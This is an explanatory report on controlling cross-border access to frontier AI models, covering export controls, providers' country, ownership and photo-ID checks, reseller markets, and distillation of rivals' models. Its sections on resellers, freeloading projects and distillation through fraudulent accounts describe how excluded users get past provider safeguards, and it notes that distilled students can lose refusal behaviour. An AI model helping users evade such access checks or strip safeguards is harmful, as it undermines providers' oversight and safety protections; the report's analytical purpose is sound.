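# Controlling Cross-Border Access to Frontier AI Models: Hosted Services, Model Outputs and Open Weights

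## What crosses the border and what control is meant to achieve

Controls on cross-border access to AI models are the laws, contract terms and technical measures by which governments and companies decide who abroad may use an AI system, learn from its outputs or keep a copy of it. They mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few firms in the United States and China make these models, and most other countries import them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent.

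On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its foreign customers had only been sending requests to Anthropic and had never held a copy of either model.

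### Using a model and holding a copy

At its core, a frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples, and the final values are the model's weights. The weights determine the model's output for a given input, as the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains in a 2024 study. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

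The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the model's weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Running a model of that size, however, takes hardware of the kind found in commercial data centres.

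Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model. A hosted model is one whose weights stay on servers the developer chooses, while others use it over the internet. People usually use it through a chat window, while other programs send requests and receive results through an API (application programming interface). For example, a law firm's document system sends the provider's server a contract, an instruction and a code that identifies the firm's account. The server checks the account, runs the model and returns an output, which may be text, computer code or a worked solution. Because each request passes through the provider's servers, the provider can keep records, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts.

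An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The term is narrower than "open source", since developers who publish weights often hold back the training data and code. Other arrangements fall between hosted services and open weights. Some providers let customers adjust a hosted model with their own data, and a developer can give the weights to vetted researchers without publishing them.

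According to the NTIA, publishing a model's weights has three effects. Users can alter the model, whether to adapt it to a neglected language or to remove its safeguards. They can run it on their own machines without showing their data to the developer. The developer can no longer see what they do with it or take it back. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could halt the distribution.

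### Use, outputs and weights

So three different things can cross a border, and much confusion in this field comes from treating them as one.

| What crosses | What the recipient gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The use of a hosted model | Answers, for as long as the account works | Monitor, limit or end the service |
| Outputs as reusable data | A lasting stock of examples | Stop the supply, but not recall what has gone |
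| Weights | The model itself, to run and alter | Very little, once the weights are public |

When a foreign customer uses a hosted model, the technology stays where it was. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. Whether American law can treat such access as an export is disputed. The important practical point is that the provider can end the service, which leaves the customer with nothing to run.

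Outputs are more awkward to control because whether their use is ordinary depends on what the recipient later does with them, which the provider cannot see. An answer might help a programmer in Jakarta fix a fault, but a rival company could save the same answer, along with many others, and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to looking for needles in a haystack (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

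Weights can cross a border by publication, theft or agreement. Transfer by agreement gets less attention than it deserves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led alliance to build frontier models and sets out two ways of serving a partner country. The partner's users could call the model through a central API, or a licensed body in that country could receive the weights and run the service itself. A partner with the weights would no longer depend on another country to keep the service running. The supplying country would have to trust the partner's security, because a leak could not be undone.

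### Who wants control, and for what

The US government wants to keep the strongest capabilities from rivals and hostile users, but this is in tension with its aim of having the rest of the world build on American technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued for both. "Everyone in the world should be using our technology," he said in Nextgov/FCW's *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security* (2025). In an April 2026 memo, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to find ways to punish them. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation groundless.

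Promoting AI exports is consistent with restricting access if the aim is to sell AI to the world while preventing China from learning from it. The June directive, however, covered every foreign person, including allies. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) contrasts the directive with the administration's own export drive and notes other countries' growing wish for AI of their own.

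American developers have their own reasons for restricting access. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places Anthropic does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. One reason it gave was that such companies can come under legal pressure to share data or help intelligence services, so what they build with Anthropic's models may end up serving a foreign military. The other was that they might use the models to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied companies. The second reason is commercial as well as security-related, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each interest influenced the decision.

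Like the United States, China wants to hold some technology back. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 entries to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that most of the draft concerns parts of the AI industry. This is a notable change for China, whose AI companies won users abroad largely by giving their weights away.

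Governments of importing countries also have reasons to control access. One is data protection, because a request to a foreign hosted model sends the user's data abroad, and that data may include a patient's record or a ministry's draft. Another is security. Some states are also motivated by censorship, because a government that decides what newspapers may print has the same reason to care what a chatbot answers. Running an open-weight model within the country addresses the data protection concern, since the data need not leave.

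Importers also fear losing the service. Woodward and Rogoyski regard access to a frontier model as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models in their own territory where they can, and keep open-weight models in case they lose access. They do not think most states can keep up with the leaders in training frontier models.

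Others want models to spread. Kratsios took their side on 5 August 2025, after the American developer OpenAI had released two open-weight models. He wrote that the United States should have the best open models, both as a base for other people's inventions and as an export, in a post that appears in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official*. He presented this as a change from a year earlier, when, he said, policymakers in Washington had been debating a ban. Some may have been, but NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), which gave the previous administration's official advice, already recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions, so the change was smaller than he suggested.

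The case for releasing weights rests partly on the fact that not everyone can afford to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without published weights, poorer regions may be shut out of AI's benefits and fewer outside researchers can look for a model's flaws. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues that American leadership depends less on any single frontier model than on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face on the side of openness, although OpenAI has also released open-weight models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in openness because it sells the chips on which people run downloaded models.

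### Chokepoints and friction

Controlling access requires a chokepoint, a place that most traffic must pass through and that one actor can close, such as a provider's login, a payment network or a chip supplier. American technology policy towards China has relied on chokepoints for years, especially for advanced chips. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes the reasoning that controlling the critical points of the innovation economy will slow China's rise, but argues that the spread of open-weight models is much harder to contain than physical supply chains.

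The objection is strongest for published weights. A hosted model has an obvious control point in the provider's login. A provider that controls access also controls the supply of outputs, though it must identify which paying customers are distilling the model. Once weights are published, the only remaining control point is the hardware, because a very large model needs a data centre whose owner a government can identify.

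Few chokepoints block access completely, but a control can still matter when people get round it, because it creates friction: added cost, delay, risk or loss of quality. If a popular website removes a model, someone determined will still find a copy, but the removal hinders many casual users with bad intentions. How useful this is depends on whom the control was meant to stop.

### Four yardsticks

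It is therefore better to ask four questions about each control than to ask only whether it works: how many excluded users still get access, how much money and effort that takes them, how long the control delays them in gaining a capability, and how much it burdens legitimate users.

Critics most readily judge access controls by leakage, the number of excluded users who get in anyway. Anthropic has acknowledged that companies from restricted regions kept using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025 that some people in China use American chatbots that are not offered there. Neither gave a number, and good numbers will always be scarce because people who evade a ban have reason to look like ordinary customers. A simple count also gives a student the same weight as a weapons laboratory.

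For excluded users who evade the controls, friction means spending more money, getting a worse or less reliable service, and risking the loss of their account in the middle of a project. High friction deters people who have little money or only a passing interest, but it will not deter an intelligence agency.

Delay is the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and the moment the excluded party has it from any source, including its own laboratories. Any estimate of how much delay a control causes is a guess about what would have happened without it. The practical effect of a lag is easier to see. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though the evaluators had switched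 off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had access to them in that form. A few months' lead on such tasks gives defenders time to repair their systems. But a ban can also shorten later delays. According to RTÉ, the absence of American chatbots from China spurred the growth of Chinese ones.

The burden on legitimate users is the easiest of the four to overlook because counts of evaders do not include it. Judged by leakage alone, the June shutdown was nearly perfect because it cut off everyone's access to the two models. But businesses and government users in allied countries lost a service without warning or a contractual remedy. Reddie recounts that about two weeks passed before the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Everyday controls place smaller burdens on legitimate users, such as identity checks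 and wrongly blocked accounts.

A control that fails to prevent leakage can still delay competitors. In September 2026, a year after its rules shut out Chinese-owned companies, Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. If so, excluded firms had still been gaining access. But a developer that keeps losing its accounts gathers training data more slowly, and its next model may come out later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, gives an earlier estimate that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three to six months, and suggests that the gap for Chinese models could reach nine months if defences against distillation hold back their development further.

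The evidence for that delay is still thin. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3. From 19 November, a second American control restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* relays a report from unnamed sources that Zhipu's next model was behind schedule and that this rule could push it into 2027. Neither article separates the delay caused by lost outputs from the delay caused by lost computing power.

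## How providers restrict access to hosted models by country and identity

AI companies control who can log in to their hosted models, and they can tighten access without waiting for a new law. They began with lists of permitted countries and later added checks on payment, ownership and identity, largely because excluded users kept getting past the earlier restrictions. All of these checks rely on indirect signs of who is using the model and on whose behalf, such as a network address, a bank card, an entry in a company register or a photograph of a passport.

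### Country lists, locations and payments

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists most of the world's countries and territories but omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, among others. OpenAI has a similar list for its API and publishes no separate list of exclusions, so any country not listed is unsupported. Anthropic also uses a list of supported countries. Companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use its commercial services even before it tightened its rules in 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

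OpenAI's list of places where ChatGPT is available includes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan but not Hong Kong or Venezuela, so such lists are not rankings of governments. OpenAI does not explain individual entries, and someone in Venezuela cannot tell from the list whether ChatGPT is unavailable there because of sanctions, a security concern or a commercial decision.

To enforce a country list, a provider has to work out where each user is. In 2025 Anthropic offered paid plans for its chatbot, Claude, only to customers physically located in a supported region. Because it cannot observe location directly, it looks up the country that the connection's network address probably belongs to. The address is that of the last machine to pass on the request, which may be in a different country from the user.

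Payment details can also indicate where a user is. Anthropic told customers whose card payments failed to check the billing address and the card's country of origin against its list of supported billing locations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that people who use a payment method from outside its supported countries will lose access. Phone numbers are another indicator. OpenAI's help centre has entries on phone verification and on its blocking of internet-based numbers, which are less reliable evidence of where their owners live.

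OpenAI describes some of the resulting mistakes. Someone who opened an account in a supported country may be unable to log in while visiting an unsupported one. The error can persist after they return home, apparently because the browser keeps data from the trip. OpenAI suggests clearing that data, and if nothing works, its support staff can help cancel the subscription. The payment rule also causes mistakes. A Venezuelan living in Madrid is in a supported country, but OpenAI's rule would block her if she still paid with a Venezuelan card.

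### Who owns the customer

A location check cannot block a Chinese company's office in Singapore, because the office is outside China. Anthropic aimed its ownership rule of September 2025 at such offices. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which cites the Financial Times, lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. It also cites the newspaper's finding that Chinese companies were using a growing number of Singapore subsidiaries to get round controls and acquire American technology.

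Anthropic excludes any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported jurisdiction. This includes organisations more than 50 per cent owned by companies headquartered in such a jurisdiction, but Anthropic's announcement gives no test for control below that threshold. Indirect holdings count, so the rule covers a Singapore firm that belongs to a Dutch holding company if a group in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The plural "companies" suggests that the holdings of two Chinese companies with 30 per cent each are counted together. Because the majority-ownership clause depends on where the owning companies are headquartered and not on nationality, it does not cover a Toronto start-up personally owned by a Chinese citizen.

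Anthropic can see the name, address and payment details that a business customer enters, and it can check company registers. It has to infer the rest of the ownership chain, which may run through places whose registers do not name the real owners. The rule therefore works best on firms that do not try to hide who owns them.

Anthropic's ownership rule also deliberately excludes many firms that pose no obvious threat. A majority-Chinese-owned company in Singapore that sells bookkeeping software, for example, is excluded regardless of how it uses Claude, because Anthropic's concern is the legal pressure that the company could come under. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) describes the rule alongside public calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for technological sanctions on China.

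Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but the country lists had already done so. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) more accurately called it the first public move by a major American AI firm to block customers because of foreign ownership.

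### Photo identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes the company's estimate that the process usually takes less than five minutes. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that a privacy policy in force from 8 July formalized the checks for consumer accounts.

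According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may check a user's identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The ID must be a physical original, and Anthropic does not accept scans, mobile driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images used for verification. Someone who verifies on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number.

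A successful check shows that a live face matches the photograph on a document that appears genuine. Anthropic has to infer that the same person will keep using the account, and that they are using it for themselves. A passport also can't show whether a customer meets the other rules, because it establishes nationality, while the country list depends on location and the ownership rule on who owns the business. Those rules exclude a British citizen in Shanghai but may allow a Chinese citizen in London.

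Most of the verification failures Anthropic describes have simple causes, such as a blurred photograph, an expired document or a wrong registration number. Users get several attempts and can then ask the company to review their case. That does not help a refugee with only temporary papers, or someone with a digital driving licence and no passport. Some people will also refuse on principle to provide a face scan. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm identity and not to train models on it, but users have to trust the company to keep both promises.

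Anthropic checks the identity of only some users, which spares most customers the burden but lets some excluded users go unchecked. Qian (2026) says in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering a check. Anthropic could narrow this gap by checking everybody, but it would then have to ask every honest customer for a passport.

### Vetted access to the strongest functions

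A provider can instead restrict the capabilities that worry it most, especially hacking, to users it has approved in advance. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive security work. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, far fewer countries than those where people can open ordinary accounts.

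An attacker looking for a flaw in a piece of software and the engineer who has to repair it can make the same request of a model. Vetting deals with this problem, which location and identity checks do not address. Providers' written rules do not always help honest engineers either. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five AI companies as of November 2025 and found that they left security researchers, among others, unsure whether legitimate work was permitted.

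A provider that vets an organisation can examine its identity, record and purpose once, instead of guessing the intent behind each request. The provider must still infer that the organisation will guard its credentials and supervise its staff. This layer probably lets through fewer unauthorised users than the others, because people can examine 150 organisations individually but not millions of accounts.

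The main drawback of giving access to only a small number of users is that it can exclude legitimate defenders. A large bank or software company is easy to recognise as a defender. A freelance researcher, a regional hospital or the volunteers who maintain a widely used free program may need the same help but find it harder to show that they qualify. If an attacker gets a comparable capability from another source, the excluded defenders are worse off than if nobody had it.

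### How many excluded users get in

The best early measurement of leakage comes from scientific writing. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia in 2023, so scientists there would hardly have used it if the restriction had worked. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, which are papers posted online before journals publish them. Early versions of the chatbot overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the original and polished versions apart. The classifier did better than two commercial detectors on the researchers' test sets, which included papers whose authors had disclosed using AI.

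They then ran the classifier over three preprint collections, one each for physics and computing, biology, and medicine. By August 2023 about 12.6 per cent of the preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use. Use was 7.7 per cent higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. The gap opened before the first major language model legal in China became widely available, so a domestic substitute does not explain it.

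The restriction may have reduced use despite the higher rate. Scientists who write in a second language have more use for a tool that polishes English, and they might have used it even more without the restriction. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and they still found higher use where OpenAI restricted access. The comparison makes a large deterrent effect unlikely for this group, but it cannot rule out some effect because the countries differ in other ways.

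Scientists are among the hardest users to block with such a restriction. They have strong reasons to want the tool, many have the technical skills to get it, and a co-author abroad can quickly use it to polish an abstract. The findings also predate the ownership rule and the photo checks. The method relies on wording typical of early ChatGPT, so it would need rebuilding for the models of 2026.

More recent usage figures by country are hard to interpret because they depend on where users appear to be. Anyone who successfully disguises their location counts towards the wrong country, so China's figure could stay near zero even if many people there used the service. Qian reports that Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026, and hints that Chinese users account for part of this. They may, but Singapore is also rich and has many technology and finance firms that would use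 Claude heavily anyway.

Public program code is a better source, because it can show where a program sends its requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences on AI and language technology. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these (23 per cent) sent requests to at least one reseller. By searching for the same addresses in other public code, they identified 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers after peer review.

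These counts miss anyone who kept the reseller's address out of the published code. But exclusion is only one reason to use a reseller. The services also sold models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Zhang and colleagues mention high official prices and payment barriers as well as regional restrictions.

The same caution applies to a newer market in repackaged free access. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that give other programs free access to 64 AI services. Of the 62 services whose terms they could obtain, 58 explicitly forbid at least one of the practices involved. About half of the projects used at least one of DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and ChatGPT. The first two are Chinese, so much of this activity must be about avoiding payment and has little to do with borders.

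According to Hou and colleagues, 93 per cent of the projects dated from 2026, which suggests rapid growth. The figure may overstate that growth if owners deleted older projects that had stopped working. The number of projects also doesn't show how many people used them, and interest was concentrated in a few. Ten projects had 89 per cent of all the stars, which programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub use to mark projects they like.

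### What a reseller's customer gets

Qian reports that Chinese resellers usually charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official rates for Anthropic's models, and that their market has continued despite the identity checks of April 2026. An excluded user may therefore pay less than a permitted one. The drawbacks are in the service the customer receives.

Zhang and colleagues audited three of their 17 resellers between September and December 2025. They put the same questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each reseller and through the official APIs. The most striking difference was on questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API and about 37.00 per cent through the resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, the same model scored more than 40 percentage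 points lower through each of the three resellers than through the official API.

The researchers conjecture that the medical result arose because the resellers supplied the right model but turned off its reasoning steps or cut them short to save money. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed their identification test, which compares a model's characteristic responses with those of known models, at all three resellers they audited. Qian instead cites the medical result as evidence that the resellers had swapped in a cheaper model. She also describes the study as an audit of all 17 services, but the researchers audited only three and declined to generalise to the rest.

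Model swapping is more likely elsewhere. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the identification test, and another three matched the official model poorly. One reseller charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5 but returned answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with models whose identity the researchers knew, the test was right 96 per cent of the time.

Quality also varied a good deal. On mathematics and science questions, one reseller averaged only 2.64 points below the official APIs. Price did not predict accuracy, so a customer could not have used it to find this reseller, although a sample of 24 would reveal only a strong relationship between the two.

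A later audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covered newer models and more services. The researchers bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 intermediaries, some of which may have been authorised. Ten advertised prices below the official ones, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version could answer and cheaper models tended to get wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheaper services differed measurably from the official model in accuracy, as did two of the other ten. A gap this wide would appear about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the result suggests a link with price but does not establish one.

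When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six services differed again. Seven of the 35 service-model pairs had changed category, some for the better and some for the worse. Passing the test is weak evidence in any case. When the researchers simulated replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper model from the same family, the test missed the substitution 96 per cent of the time.

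The researchers also found that a low price can be misleading. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. For one question, the official count was 36, while two of the services reported 4,416. The researchers could compare reported usage with the account balance at only one of the five, and that service charged for the extra tokens. On short requests, such a surplus can reduce an advertised discount.

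Wu and colleagues sent every request from the United States and considered only services that had an English interface and accepted credit cards or PayPal. Resellers that serve customers inside China could be better or worse. Still, both models were recent, so using an intermediary does not necessarily mean a long wait for new models.

A customer can test for poor answers, but a loss of confidentiality may leave no trace. The connection to a reseller is usually encrypted, but the reseller has to decrypt each request before passing it on, and at that point it can read, change or store the text. Wu and colleagues could check only for changes, not whether anyone was keeping copies. They found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless programming requests. In the first round, however, four services returned instructions for the customer's software to use a tool when the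 request had expressly ruled that out.

A programmer's prompts may include unreleased source code and the reasoning behind a design. Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some resellers make their real profit by selling records of these prompts, including for training other models, but she could not verify how common this is. She also reports warnings that the records could be used for fraud or blackmail. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services they studied, so a wronged customer would have little recourse. Four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote.

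A reseller may be good enough for a student who wants a paragraph polished, but it is a bad choice for a doctor checking a dose or a scientist whose paper makes claims about a named model. Zhang and colleagues tested how readily models gave harmful answers when people tried to bypass their safeguards. The scores through resellers were sometimes well above the official ones and sometimes well below, so a safety study that used resellers could reach false conclusions about the model it meant to test.

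When a user comes through a reseller, the provider's safety staff see the reseller's account, which mixes many people's requests together. Qian points out that this makes it harder to trace a harmful request to a person and to stop that person by closing an account. An exclusion meant to improve security can therefore hide the users a provider would most want to watch.

### Do large firms stay away?

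Defenders of these controls can accept most of this evidence and reply that the main targets have always been large companies, which have more to lose than students and freelance programmers.

A car maker or a bank needs contracts, invoices and a service that will still exist next year, and the resellers that Zhang and colleagues found could seldom offer any of these. Such companies also have trade secrets to protect. Chinese law is also an obstacle for resellers, since AI services in China need official registration. Qian observes that small unregistered resellers mostly escape punishment but that the risk rises with size, which makes it hard for a large, dependable one to develop.

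Anthropic's own estimate of its losses also suggests that the ownership rule affected customers it already knew about. TRT World reported that the rule could affect hundreds of millions in revenue, and Semafor reported that an executive had discussed the loss with the Financial Times. If the estimate is roughly right, firms under Chinese ownership had been buying Claude openly and on a large scale, because a company can only turn away customers it can identify. The rule gave Anthropic grounds to stop serving them.

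But a firm that stops buying access openly may still be using the model. According to Qian, resellers' customers include businesses that use the models for internal work. Staff can also use personal accounts without their employer's knowledge. Rival AI developers have the strongest motive for covert use, and Qian notes that Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of it in February 2026, about five months after the rule took effect. Such a company had no authorised account to lose, and it risks little at home because, Qian says, the Chinese government is not especially keen to keep its developers away from American models.

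According to Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman, quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, the company uses a range of changing detection systems, including identity checks, and has worked to disrupt the networks that supply Claude in China. He describes continuing enforcement and does not suggest that the problem is solved.

The threat of exclusion probably deters a large firm most when its use of Claude would be visible, for example when it builds a public product on Claude and has to tell customers and auditors what the product runs on. It deters much less when a research team wants answers for internal use. The evidence for this distinction is circumstantial. Anthropic could test part of it by using its own records to compare the number of corporate accounts and their spending before and after September 2025.

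## Distillation: how a rival learns from a model's outputs

An AI developer that gets past a rival's access rules often wants training data more than answers. It gives the stronger model, the teacher, many tasks and trains its own model, the student, on the outputs. This is called distillation, and most of it is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

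The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model to compete with it. OpenAI's terms restrict this, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A company that does it anyway breaches its contract. Whether it has also stolen a trade secret is an open legal question.

### From questions to a trained student

A small, openly published project shows the basic procedure. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using o1, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. For a 2026 investigation carried by NDTV, Reuters reviewed the paper along with more than 300 Chinese documents in total, including patents, company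 disclosures, job advertisements and government papers.

The developer first chooses tasks. A student improves mainly on the kinds of work its examples cover, so it makes sense to pick skills in which the teacher is clearly ahead. The campaigns Anthropic says it detected concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out work over many steps). The teacher can also help write the tasks.

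The developer then sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers. Each request and its output make up one exchange. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Once the American model has solved a hard problem, the Chinese team can use the solution for as long as it likes.

Some of the answers will be wrong or badly written, and the student would learn from those too, so the developer filters them. It can run code to see whether it works, or compare a mathematical result with a known solution, but prose is harder to check. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. The teacher can also do the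 refining and scoring. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman describe developers using a stronger model to clean and score datasets they already have, which would otherwise take a lot of paid labour.

Next comes training by imitation. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developer gives the student a task, x, together with the teacher's answer, which consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T. It then calculates how probable each of those tokens was under the student, given the task and the tokens before it. The imitation loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, added up over the answer:

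L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training changes the student's weights in small steps that reduce the total loss over all the examples. The student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, and to write similar things on similar tasks.

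A developer can also use the teacher as a grader in reinforcement learning, a second kind of training. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way, to mark answers against a list of criteria. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it can find solutions the teacher never wrote, but it can also learn bad behaviour that the grader happens to reward.

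Grading uses up exchanges quickly. If a student makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, the teacher has 80,000 answers to grade in a single pass. To reduce the number of exchanges, a developer can train its own grader on the teacher's rankings of pairs of answers.

### What imitation can transfer

The formula does not include the teacher's weights. The student's developer gets only text from the teacher and must supply the student's design, earlier training and hardware itself. When Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015, the student could learn from all the probabilities the teacher assigned, but a customer of a hosted model normally sees only the tokens it produces. Toner concludes that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, though it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of training.

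The loss also covers only the tasks in the dataset. Thousands of coding examples will do little for a student's medical knowledge. Similarly, if the developer collects no examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests, the student has no refusals to imitate, and its developer must add safeguards separately. Anthropic thinks models built this way are unlikely to keep the original protections. Only the behavior the developer selects carries over. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

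Another limit is that training counts every token equally. A 500-token solution may depend on one digit, and a student that matches the other 499 tokens will have a low loss and a wrong answer. Imitation therefore passes on a format, a tone or the habit of working in steps well, but getting the answer right depends more on the student's existing ability. The Shanghai researchers started with a capable model of 72 billion weights. Their 10,750 examples could hardly have taught it mathematics from scratch, but they could change how it used what it had already learned.

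Students also tend to go wrong in long tasks. During imitation, the student learns to predict each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can take it into situations its examples never covered. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem, which is one reason developers want a grader as well as a stock of answers.

### The disclosures of February 2026

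Three American companies published accusations within two weeks of each other. OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. It said Chinese developers had moved from collecting written-out reasoning to combining several stages, including generating and cleaning data and a form of reinforcement learning. Google reported on the same day that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes both documents.

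Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot (more than 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (more than 150,000). DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three abroad, accounted for about 1 per cent of the exchanges.

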